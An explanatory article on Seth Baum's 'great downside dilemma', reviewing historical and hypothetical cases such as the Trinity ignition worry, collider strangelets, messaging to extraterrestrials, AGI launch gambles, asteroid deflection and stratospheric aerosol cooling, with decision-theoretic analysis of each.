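# Seth Baum's great downside dilemma: technologies that could avert catastrophe or cause one

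## What the dilemma is, and earlier cases from 1945 to 2013

The great downside dilemma is the choice of whether to take a gamble that greatly improves the human condition if it works and may end civilization if it fails. Seth Baum (2014) introduced the term for decisions about new technology in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wrote the paper for a talk at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm on 17 March 2014. The paper's two main cases are spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet and building artificial general intelligence, which is AI that is capable across a wide range of domains.

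The paper opens with a game of Russian roulette. A six-chamber revolver holds one bullet, and a player who pulls the trigger and survives wins a million dollars. A healthy person with a comfortable income will probably refuse. Someone who is broke and has an illness that money could cure might accept. Both players face the same odds, but the sick one has less to lose and much more to gain.

The two choices can be compared by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Count death as zero, and let *v* be the value of the player's life now and *w* its value with the million dollars. Refusing is worth *v*, and playing has an expected value of 5/6 × *w*. Playing is therefore better only if *w* is more than 1.2 times *v*, meaning the money has to make life more than a fifth better. It probably wouldn't do that for the comfortable player, but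 it might double the value of the destitute player's remaining life. It is harder to say whether a whole civilization should gamble by the same rule.

When the player is humanity, the bullet represents a global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an event that would severely harm or destroy humanity worldwide. Baum considers the stakes to be the roughly seven billion people alive in 2014 and all later generations, including any that might settle other worlds.

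Under the definition, the benefit could be anything, including scientific knowledge or the end of poverty. The dilemma is hardest when the benefit is escape from some other catastrophe, because refusing the gamble then leaves civilization with a baseline risk, the chance that something else destroys it if nobody uses the technology. The sick player, who may not have many years left anyway, is in roughly this position. Scholars of regulation call this pattern a risk-risk tradeoff, in which a measure that lowers one risk raises another, and John Graham and Jonathan Wiener wrote a book about it, *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). Aspirin, for example, relieves pain but can make the stomach bleed. A doctor who gets that tradeoff wrong can notice and change the prescription, whereas a civilization that loses Baum's gamble may not get a second try.

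### The Trinity test

Baum's earliest precedent is the Trinity test, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon, in New Mexico in July 1945. The worry about the test dated from 1942, when perhaps eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley to discuss bomb design and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the fireball made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might heat the neighbouring air until it fused too. The burning could then spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, and they discussed the problem at Compton's holiday house in Michigan, as Wiescher and Langanke recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

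A fusion reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so even in a bomb's fireball very few come close enough to fuse. Some of the energy released when they do fuse goes to electrons, and hot electrons radiate X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so this energy escapes instead of heating the surroundings.

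Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked this out in a Los Alamos report, assuming the more dangerous case wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they based their estimate on the full geometric size of the nucleus. Later experiments at Oak Ridge showed that this estimate was too high. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most it could yield. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter.

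Baum quotes the end of this report, where its three writers call "further work on the subject highly desirable", and then says that the physicists went ahead and took the risk. This sequence is wrong, because Baum's own reference dates the report to 1946, the year after the test. By then its writers were also thinking about far larger bombs, including the hydrogen bomb that Teller wanted to build.

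The evidence for what anyone knew before July 1945 is largely recollection. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, remembered working on the problem in 1942 and finding ignition "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Konopinski then did better calculations, and the answer was "absolutely clear" before the test. An early written source is consistent with his account. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes the project's technical history, in which David Hawkins wrote in 1947 that energy losses exceeded production "no matter how high the temperature". Hawkins dated this work to the project's early period. At three million electronvolts, far hotter than any fission bomb, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

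Teller was less categorical. In October 1945 he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Decades later, he told Web of Stories that postwar measurements and calculations had reduced the risk from "one in a million" to zero. Wiescher and Langanke also stress that before Trinity nobody had experimental data on the fusion rates, so nobody could strictly rule ignition out.

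These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The missing measurement mattered less because the early calculations already used the highest fusion rate that theory allowed. The argument itself could still have contained a mistake, which using a worst-case rate would not rule out. Later tests made such a mistake look very unlikely. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, some 2,500 times the yield of Trinity, without igniting the atmosphere.

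Popular accounts put a figure on the remaining doubt. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the physics for such a number. Bethe, whom Kent consulted through an intermediary, supposed that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". The real dilemma therefore seems to have been brief and confined to 1942. Although Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, by the morning of the test the people who knew the calculations best do not appear to have thought they risked igniting it.

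### Particle colliders

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, came to Compton's figure through a later scare, which Baum leaves out. Around 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical "strange" matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable and have a negatively charged form, and the collider would have to be able to make it. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt all of this.

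Two groups also argued from observation. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and stars don't seem to be turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Dar and colleagues used the evidence from stars to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years, a bound they called "safe and stringent".

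Kent multiplied this probability by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The other group, Busza and colleagues, had at first described even a bound of 1 in 5,000 as a comfortable margin, but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

Kent accepted that the true risk might be exactly zero, since a bound gives only the maximum, but he argued that these bounds could not reassure anyone by themselves. British rules for nuclear waste required operators to keep the risk of some accidents that might kill a handful of people to about one in a million per year. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and the bound from Dar and colleagues was about two million times higher. If the loss of future generations also counts, Kent's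 limit falls to 10⁻²².

Kent proposed that society agree in advance on acceptable limits for risk, and that experts with no stake in an experiment establish well before it starts whether it can meet them. One objection is that such limits ignore the benefits of the research. Kent partly conceded this, but replied that anyone relying on the benefits should say so openly and stop calling the risk negligible. He also argued that a man-made risk is not acceptable just because it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, since facing one danger does not justify creating another that people could avoid.

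That last reply works for RHIC, which would do nothing about asteroids. RHIC offered only knowledge, so turning it down would have left civilization no more exposed than before, and a fixed ceiling on its risk makes sense. The reply works less well for the hardest form of Baum's dilemma, where the risky technology is supposed to remove the other danger. Refusing the technology then carries a risk of its own, and nobody can set the ceiling without first estimating that risk.

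### Messages to extraterrestrials

Baum's other precedent is messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), which means deliberately sending signals to possible civilizations around other stars. In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and colleagues used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message toward a star cluster 25,000 light years away. No reply could reach Earth for about 50,000 years. Baum calls this a great downside dilemma because nobody could say whether a civilization that answered would bring knowledge and help, or would enslave or kill humanity.

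Earth also gives itself away by accident, through radar and television. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, which the journal *Space Policy* published in 2013 and of which Baum was a co-author, asked how much deliberate messages add to that leakage. The distance at which a signal is detectable rises with the square root of the transmitter's power and of how tightly it focuses the beam. It falls with the square root of the bandwidth, so a signal smeared over many frequencies fades into the receiver's noise much sooner. For a watcher with one square kilometre of antenna, they estimated these ranges:

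| Transmitter | Bandwidth (hertz) | Detectable range (light years) |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrowband | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| US Air Force PAVE PAWS radar | 0.1 | 60,000 |
| Television carrier wave, one station | 1 | 50 |
| Lone Signal | 60,000 | 1.5 |

Lone Signal was a 2013 project that transmitted messages from members of the public into space. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so an observer there with an antenna of that size would have missed them. Baum discloses in a footnote that Lone Signal paid him to contribute to the risk analysis, which found no significant danger. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and it is correct, but the transmitter specifications came from Lone Signal.

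For messages in general, Haqq-Misra and colleagues wrote the value of transmitting, in simplified form, as

*U* = *p* × *M* + *E* − *C*

Here *p* is the probability that somebody detects the signal, *M* is the expected value of the response (negative if harm outweighs benefit), *E* is the side benefit in education and research, and *C* is the cost. The probability *p* depends on the volume of space the signal covers, the number of civilizations in the galaxy, and the share of them that keep suitable telescopes. Humans control only the volume. Estimates of the number of civilizations ran from one (humanity alone) to ten thousand. The team gave no figure for *M* because nobody has observed an extraterrestrial civilization.

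Their case for tolerating weak messages avoids this gap. A message fainter than the leakage barely changes *p*, so *M* hardly matters. But a powerful, long-running beacon would change *p*, and the answer would then depend entirely on *M*.

Even the comparison with leakage is open to dispute. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, Billingham and Benford (2011) agreed that past messages were faint, but thought no credible receiver could have picked up Earth's leakage as a message either. If they are right, Earth may be less exposed than the leakage argument assumes, and a strong beacon would be a new step. They called for a moratorium until international consultations had dealt with the risk, and for listening in the meantime. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio scientist, argued for sending messages in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, presenting it as a way to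 break the silence of the universe and tell other civilizations that they have company.

Institutions have not settled whether to send messages to extraterrestrials. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles in 1989 for what to do after detecting a signal, and supplemented them in 1995 with a draft declaration on sending messages. Its committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has been revising its rules since 2022, according to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), but that work covers the search and its aftermath. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes further than Zaitsev and treats finding friendly aliens as a way to reduce human-made risks. On that view, contact is the hardest kind of downside dilemma, because people would be taking one risk to escape another.

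More study may not help. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), by Haqq-Misra, argues that the question of net benefit or harm is "fundamentally undecidable", in which case a moratorium that lasts until the question is answered would never end. Even if that formal claim is wrong, the case differs from Trinity. Physicists could put a limit on what nitrogen nuclei would do before anyone had measured them, because they already understood the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an unknown civilization would respond to discovering Earth.

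## How Baum's 2014 paper weighs the gamble

Baum concludes that a sound decision about a risky technology requires estimates of the probability that it fails, the severity of the harm if it does, and humanity's prospects if nobody uses it. Nobody can estimate the first two for messages to extraterrestrials. He thinks even good estimates would not be enough without procedures that stop people from taking bad risks. He wants the scientists and engineers who build these technologies to work with regulators on such procedures.

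Baum does not put figures on the three quantities for either of his main cases. He asks some numerical questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) but leaves them unanswered.

### Double or nothing

Baum considers an AGI that is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the human population, with people living as well as before. The expected population is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the present one, the same as without the AGI, and he asks whether humanity should therefore be indifferent. If the chance of doubling rises to 51%, the expected population rises by 2%, and anyone who judges by that number alone should launch. He also asks about populations ten or a thousand times the present size. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold increase would justify a launch with a 99.8% chance of killing everyone.

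The 51% bet looks much worse when repeated. Baum does not discuss repetition, but humanity would have, for example, a 0.51¹⁰ probability of surviving ten such gambles, or about 0.1%. The expected population would still grow by 22%, entirely because humanity ends up with 1,024 times as many people in the one case in 840 where it wins every time.

The economist Tyler Cowen put the same odds to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths did not interact with the old one. The judge in his fraud case later described him as a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth. Cowen's *Be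 careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) includes both that remark and the original exchange.

### When refusing is also dangerous

Baum's other question is whether anyone should launch an AGI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if, without it, humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI removed every other danger, launching it would raise the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. But a successful AGI might remove only some of them.

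A simple formula, which Baum does not give, illustrates how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that the technology destroys civilization, *q* the baseline risk, and *r* the share of the baseline risk that remains after the technology succeeds. Without the technology, civilization survives with probability 1 − *q*. With it, civilization has to survive first the technology and then whatever danger is left. Someone who cares only about survival should therefore use the technology if

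(1 − *p*)(1 − *rq*) > 1 − *q*

With Baum's numbers, this becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.6*r*) > 0.4, which holds only if *r* is below one third, so the AGI would have to remove more than two thirds of the other risk to be worth launching. If it removed none, launching would cut the chance of survival to 20%. If *p* is larger than *q*, launching lowers the chance of survival whatever the value of *r*.

The formula treats every failure as permanent destruction, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which advanced civilization never recovers, so it leaves out the second of Baum's quantities. It also leaves out timing. A failed AGI might kill everyone at once, whereas a baseline risk of 1% a year takes about 91 years to add up to 60%. Most people alive today would live out their lives before the baseline danger occurred, so they might reasonably refuse a gamble that improves civilization's odds overall.

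Those years also give people time to make the technology safer. Baum wrote in 2014 that people did not yet have to make either of the main decisions he considered, and that research should begin at once. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the baseline risk is 1% a year, that ten years of work would cut the technology's risk of failure from 50% to 25%, and that success would remove all other risk. Launching now would give a 50% chance of survival, while waiting ten years would give 0.99¹⁰ × 0.75, or about 68%.

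The case for waiting in this example is fairly robust. It would still hold if the work only reduced the risk of failure to 44%, or if the baseline risk were 3% a year. The advantage disappears when the baseline risk reaches a little under 4% a year, because civilization would be too likely to end before the safer version was ready. The calculation also assumes that nobody else launches the unsafe version in the meantime.

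### Three rules for deciding

Expected value uses all three quantities and counts both survival and the quality of what survives. It becomes problematic when the prizes are very large. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine that God grants a dying person one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, and predictably dies soon afterwards.

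Beckstead and Thomas call a rule reckless if, for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, a large enough prize at that probability counts as better. Expected value is reckless whenever value has no upper limit. One way to avoid this is to suppose that value levels off. If doubling the population makes the world only one and a half times as good, 51% odds are not good enough, just as a million dollars would not persuade someone who already lives comfortably to play Russian roulette.

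This reply works against Baum's version of the bet but not against every version. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad*, argues that Bankman-Fried got this question right, though he was reckless in general. In its version, the winner gets slightly more than double everything the player values, so the prize already accounts for any diminishing returns, and someone who still refuses has to reject maximizing expected value.

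Levelling off also creates a problem, because once the payoff is close to the ceiling, the rule rejects any improvement, however great, that makes the payoff slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They show that every way of ranking gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. A non-transitive ranking can put A above B and B above C without putting A above C.

Maximizing the chance of survival is an extreme form of timidity. It counts all surviving civilizations as equally good, so anyone following it would refuse to end poverty and disease if doing so came with a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Baum comes close to this rule when he writes about cooling the planet. He thinks that if civilization could survive ordinary warming but not the sudden warming after a halt in the cooling, it may be best not to start cooling, no matter how painful ordinary warming would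 be or how unlikely a halt is.

Expected value would often support Baum's position, because he counts the possible billions of years of later civilization among the stakes, and a few centuries of cooler weather are worth little by comparison. But his rule applies to a catastrophe "however unlikely", while under expected value a small enough risk would not outweigh the benefit of cooling. The two rules can also lead to different choices when the potential benefit is astronomical, as with an AGI that multiplies the population a thousandfold.

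Precautionary rules give catastrophic risks priority over ordinary benefits and don't require exact probabilities. A strict version would forbid any increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefit. Most defenders consider that too extreme and allow exceptions. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), the philosopher Stefánsson proved that two natural kinds of exception cause new problems.

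One exception is to ignore small differences in risk. A planner who ignores differences of less than one percentage point might approve ten projects in turn, each adding half a point of risk in return for a large enough benefit. The planner prefers the result of each project to what came before, but the ten together add five points, which is too large a difference to ignore. The planner therefore also prefers the starting point to the end point, which makes these preferences circular.

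The other exception lets decision-makers ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. This avoids the circularity, but nobody can safely apply it one decision at a time. Each chemical that farmers want to use might fall below the threshold while the combined risk exceeds it, even if the chemicals do not interact. Stefánsson points out that a regulator would have to assess together every chemical that anyone might ever want approved. Risky technologies that arrive one after another pose the same problem.

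Stefánsson's proofs apply where people can at least say which disasters are more likely than others. They do not cover complete ignorance, or precaution as a guide to what to believe. Defenders of the precautionary principle can also accept the proofs and reject the other principles that conflict with it, as the philosopher Daniel Steel does.

Precaution does not always favour inaction. In Baum's 60% example, launching the AGI and not launching it could both be fatal. A rule that compares the two risks would favour launching if ten percentage points is a large enough difference and success removes the other dangers. A threshold rule would not help, because both risks are far above any sensible threshold.

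### Avoiding the choice

Baum does not say which rule is right, but he suggests ways to make the choice less pressing, such as keeping humanity out of desperate circumstances. He imagines a future of severe warming and widespread poverty, with major powers close to war and no safer solution in sight. In that future, launching a risky AGI might be the right thing to do. Cutting emissions, promoting peace and helping the world's poor would make that future less likely.

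In the formula, these measures lower *q*. If they cut the baseline risk from 60% to 45%, an AGI with a 50% chance of failure could no longer improve the odds of survival, even if success removed every other danger. But this would restrain only people who weigh the gamble on behalf of humanity. A company or government that expects to profit from the technology may launch it even while the world is doing well. Baum partly allows for this when he says that the merits of the approach depend on how AGI would be developed.

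He also recommends technologies that, in his view, do not pose the dilemma, because they add no significant risk of catastrophe. Some would even reduce it:

- Sustainable design runs from bicycles to solar power. It lowers environmental risks, and often saves money or improves health as well.
- Nuclear fusion could supply abundant clean energy, enough to desalinate seawater and remove carbon dioxide from the air. It would also let humanity keep its remaining fossil fuels for warming the planet in some future ice age. Baum thought it worth funding although a recent experiment at the US National Ignition Facility had used about 100 times more energy than it generated.
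- Space colonization could let humanity survive even the destruction of Earth. Baum would not pay for it yet, because refuges on Earth offer protection more cheaply.

The claim is easiest to accept for sustainable design. Fusion reactors might help someone make material for nuclear weapons, though Baum cites work that puts this risk below that of existing fission reactors. The claim is most doubtful for space colonization, which Baum says carries "relatively little risk" without considering whether the colonies might go to war.

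Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space colonies are not necessary for survival and would themselves create severe threats, including the use of asteroids as weapons. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, to test whether an impact could change its course. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023), Deudney points out that the ability to redirect asteroids could be used to protect Earth, supply space miners with raw material, or attack an enemy. He roughly estimates that the asteroids whose orbits may cross Earth's hold at least ten million times the destructive power of all nuclear weapons.

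Deudney admits that an asteroid attack by one country on another would be close to suicide, since the attacker would suffer the climatic effects too. He worries about people living on Mars or among the asteroids, who would not share Earth's fate and might eventually regard its inhabitants as another species.

*Not so dark skies*, a reply in The Space Review, is strongest on the third of Baum's quantities. It objects that *Dark Skies* never compares a future with colonies to one without them, in which a single nuclear war or large impact could wipe out humanity. It also argues that asteroids make poor weapons and that nuclear warheads are easier to hide and aim. Hitting Earth with an asteroid takes far more precision than making it miss, a suitable rock may not pass near the target for centuries, and tracking systems would probably notice the change of course.

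These points weaken the asteroid scenario, but they do not justify classing space colonization as safe again. The Space Review criticizes Deudney for quantifying nothing but gives no probabilities either, and it says it is impossible to predict how settlement would affect the likelihood of war. If colonies could protect humanity from some catastrophes and cause others, they pose a great downside dilemma, though probably a distant one. The disagreement has little practical effect for now, because Baum would put off colonization due to its cost and Deudney would put it off for at least several centuries due to its dangers.

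In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) later proposed preserving Earth and its surroundings for existing life while using the rest of the cosmos to create as much moral value as possible. Their proposal describes an end state, whereas Deudney's objection concerns the process of getting there.

### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

Deflecting asteroids raises a similar problem long before anyone lives on Mars. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had argued that people were more likely to misuse deflection technology than to need it, which they called the "deflection dilemma". In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) examined a nearer-term version, in which the danger comes from the explosives used to deflect the asteroid. His comparison of the risks is much fuller than the numerical questions in his 2014 paper.

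The test is whether a nuclear deflection programme would reduce the risk from asteroids by more than it increased the risk of violent conflict. Other methods, such as ramming an asteroid with a spacecraft, could prevent many impacts, so Baum did not credit the nuclear programme with preventing all of them. Assuming these methods are also in use, he found that nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which would be extremely destructive but are rare.

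For the other side of the comparison, Baum looked at how a programme might affect nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in violence. He could not establish even whether the effect would be good or bad. Countries that keep nuclear explosives for asteroids also have them available for war, which might make a major war more destructive, or make one less likely by strengthening deterrence.

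This uncertainty matters because a change in the risk of nuclear war too small to measure could cancel or double the benefit of a nuclear programme to deflect asteroids. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a collision only nuclear explosives could prevent has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. In 2014 Baum cited an estimate of 0.1% to 1% a year for nuclear war. If the two catastrophes were equally bad, a programme that raised the chance of war from 0.1% to 0.1001% would cancel its own benefit, and one that lowered it by the same amount would be twice as valuable as a programme that left the risk of war unchanged.

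Baum reached no firm conclusion and considered the analytical framework more valuable than any particular number. In a summary of the same title published by his institute, GCRI, he judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would tend to increase total risk. He calls the study the first full-length attempt at the question. He also lists other cases that call for the same treatment, including advanced AI and cooling the planet. Two more are nuclear power, which could slow climate change but make nuclear war more likely, and a world government, which might improve cooperation but become a tyranny.

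The difficulty is worrying for those other cases, because asteroid impact is perhaps the best quantified of all global catastrophic risks. Baum returned to the subject in GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* (2021). In *Publications*, a list of his work with short summaries, he gives the paper's advice as a simpler requirement that defences against asteroids and comets should reduce the risk of conflict, or at least not add to it.

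It is also uncertain how well nuclear deflection would work. A test in space would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, according to Palmer (2025), and an accident during launch could scatter radioactive material through the atmosphere. Governments may therefore never test a nuclear explosive on an asteroid, in which case its first use would be against one already heading for Earth.

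## Cooling the planet with stratospheric particles, 2013 to 2026

Volcanoes have provided a partial test of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the first of Baum's two main cases. A large eruption throws particles into the stratosphere, where they reflect sunlight and cool the planet until they fall out, usually within a few years. With SAI, aircraft would continuously release reflective particles, or gases that turn into them, and winds would spread them around the globe. Lazard explains in *Planetary Power* (2026) that past eruptions and climate models both suggest average temperatures would start to fall within months.

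SAI looks cheap for something that affects the whole planet. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Parker and Irvine allowed $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year for operations, in line with the highest estimates then available. But only a little over a third of the particle layer would remain a year after flights stopped, so someone would have to keep replacing it for as long as people wanted the cooling.

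SAI offsets the warming from greenhouse gases but leaves the gases in the air. Carbon dioxide would keep dissolving in the oceans and making them more acidic, which harms marine life. Baum wrote in 2014 that SAI does nothing about this. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra had written in *Double Catastrophe* (2013) that SAI could make acidification worse, because the oceans and other carbon sinks would absorb more carbon at lower temperatures. They also listed ozone loss, whiter skies and large shifts in rainfall as other side effects.

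Local effects remain hard to predict. Lazard reports that, for some regions, some models project more rainfall and others project less. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes simulations in which SAI could leave a "warming hole" over the North Atlantic. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, September 2026) provides more detailed versions of existing simulations so that other researchers can study such differences.

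### The double catastrophe

If the flights stopped abruptly, temperatures would climb quickly toward where they would have been without SAI. This is termination shock. Baum and his two co-authors cite simulations in which the planet warms by about 2°C a decade, ten times the rate when they were writing. Since everyone would have a strong reason to keep flying, they looked for a disaster that could stop SAI against people's wishes. Their scenario has four steps:

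1. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, and extreme weather or an approaching tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, persuades someone to start SAI.
2. SAI holds temperatures steady while emissions continue, so the amount of masked warming grows.
3. A nuclear war, pandemic or other collapse destroys society's ability to continue.
4. The particles fall out, and termination shock strikes the survivors.

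The size of the collapse needed to stop SAI depends on who runs it. If one country or a rich individual did it alone, a local war or a loss of funding could end the flights, but other countries would still be intact and could take over long enough to phase SAI out gradually. If many capable countries shared the work, only a global disaster could stop them all. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza nor the Second World War would have been enough. The shared system would be less likely to fail, but if it did, no other country would be able to take over.

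A lone operator may be the less likely case, since research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) found that rogue players probably could not take control of the planet's temperature.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the fourth step by imagining a pandemic that kills much of humanity and ends long-distance trade. The survivors farm by hand as their fuel and fertilizer run out. People have farmed this way for most of history, so the survivors would probably manage in a stable climate. But if the climate were warming rapidly, a few very hot days while crops were setting seed could ruin a harvest. Stored food would help with occasional bad years, but farmers might not know what to plant, or might lack seeds that suit the new conditions. In extreme cases, no crop they had would survive the season.

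In a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would first cool the planet sharply. Temperatures would then rise rapidly as both the smoke and the SAI particles cleared.

Baum and colleagues called all this a crude sketch, since almost nothing was known about how a collapsed society would cope with such warming. They thought the survivors might rebuild, perhaps forming a stronger civilization, but could not rule out human extinction.

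### When SAI would lower the risk

Baum and colleagues use seven equations to determine whether SAI makes permanent destruction more or less likely. The equations reduce to a simple comparison. Let *c* be the chance of a global collapse that stops SAI. Let *w* be the chance that ordinary warming permanently destroys civilization if no such collapse happens, and let *x* be the amount that termination shock adds to the chance of permanent destruction after a collapse.

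Without SAI, civilization faces either ordinary warming or the collapse. With SAI, it escapes the danger from warming but faces termination shock on top of any collapse. The danger from the collapse itself is the same in both cases and cancels out. SAI therefore lowers the total risk if

(1 − *c*) × *w* > *c* × *x*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a collapse is 10%, that ordinary warming has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization, and that termination shock adds 2%. The left side is 0.9 × 0.001, or 9 in 10,000. The right side is 0.1 × 0.02, or 20 in 10,000, so abstaining is safer. But if only a tenth of collapses stop SAI, the right side falls to about 2 in 10,000 and SAI is safer. With these numbers, SAI is safer when fewer than about 45% of collapses stop it.

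The comparison assumes that successful SAI carries almost no risk of permanent destruction, that nobody chooses to stop it, and that a collapse is equally likely with or without it. Baum and colleagues doubt the last assumption. SAI might cause a war, for example if Russia preferred a warmer climate and objected to the cooling, or it might prevent one by sparing countries the worst effects of warming.

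Even a small change of this kind could determine which option is better. In the first example, reducing the chance of collapse from 10% to 8% would make SAI the better option if a collapse alone had a 5% chance of being permanent.

### Testing the 2014 claims

These equations support Baum's 2014 suggestion that abstaining may be best however unlikely a halt is only if civilization is certain to survive ordinary warming (*w* = 0). If *w* is even 1 in 10,000 and termination shock adds 2%, SAI is safer whenever the chance of a collapse that stops it is below about 0.5%.

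Baum gives reasons to doubt that *w* is zero. Humans overheat and die when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, stays above 35°C, because sweating no longer cools them. Under some warming scenarios, much of the planet's land would sometimes exceed that limit. He also points out that civilization arose during 10,000 years of unusually stable climate and may depend on that stability. His 2024 paper, *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, is about whether climate change is a global catastrophic risk.

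Baum's argument about time is stronger. Warming could last for centuries or longer, and his estimate of a 0.1% to 1% chance of nuclear war each year, if constant, gives a chance of about 10% to 63% over a century. He says that war becomes virtually certain over "hundreds or thousands of years", but the difference between hundreds and thousands is large. The chance reaches 95% after about 300 years at the higher rate and about 3,000 years at the lower one.

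SAI might not have to last that long. Parker and Irvine calculate that operators could end it safely by removing about 1°C of cooling every 50 years. Phasing out 2°C of cooling would still take a century, and nuclear war would remain a serious possibility throughout.

The two papers also differ on research. In 2013 Baum and colleagues worried that developing SAI could create a "harmful temptation", because people suffering from severe warming might use it even if the risk to civilization made that a mistake. They argued that in that case it would be better not to develop it at all, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. In 2014 Baum wanted research to proceed immediately, so that people could decide wisely later. The two positions are compatible only if researchers can measure the risks without making SAI easier to use. Computer simulations of termination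 shock probably meet that condition, but designing better aircraft does not.

### How likely is termination shock?

Parker and Irvine think earlier writers focused on how bad termination shock would be and neglected how likely it was. Most simulations combined very high emissions with enough SAI to cancel all further warming, then stopped the SAI instantly and forever. Termination shock would happen only if SAI were masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly, and stayed off for many months.

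The first condition matters because only about half of the eventual warming from a sudden stop occurs within ten years. If SAI were cooling the planet by 0.4°C, stopping it suddenly would add roughly 0.2°C in the first decade, which is no faster than warming under an optimistic emissions scenario. For a sudden stop to add 2°C in a decade, SAI would have to be masking about 4°C.

The third condition gives people time to respond. A month after the last flight, 92% of the particles would still be in place, and more than half would remain after eight months. The oceans would delay the warming further. Any country with spare aircraft could therefore restart SAI before temperatures rose much. Terrorists would have to disable hundreds of planes at many airfields and then prevent anyone from replacing them. Opponents of SAI who came to power in one country could not stop it elsewhere. Parker and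 Irvine compare them to opponents of a nuclear power plant, who don't usually ask for a meltdown, and doubt that many would want SAI to stop suddenly.

An economic collapse would also have to be extreme to make restarting SAI unaffordable. If the 20 largest economies cooperated, world output could fall by 90% before a restart cost them more than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. Survivors could therefore afford SAI, but they might not have working airfields, trained crews or a functioning government.

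Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or an unprecedented pandemic could stop SAI despite these precautions. They reply that this risk is not unique to SAI, since modern farming and medicine would fail too. They also admit that governments might not build the backups, and that a system no country can stop could trap the people it harms.

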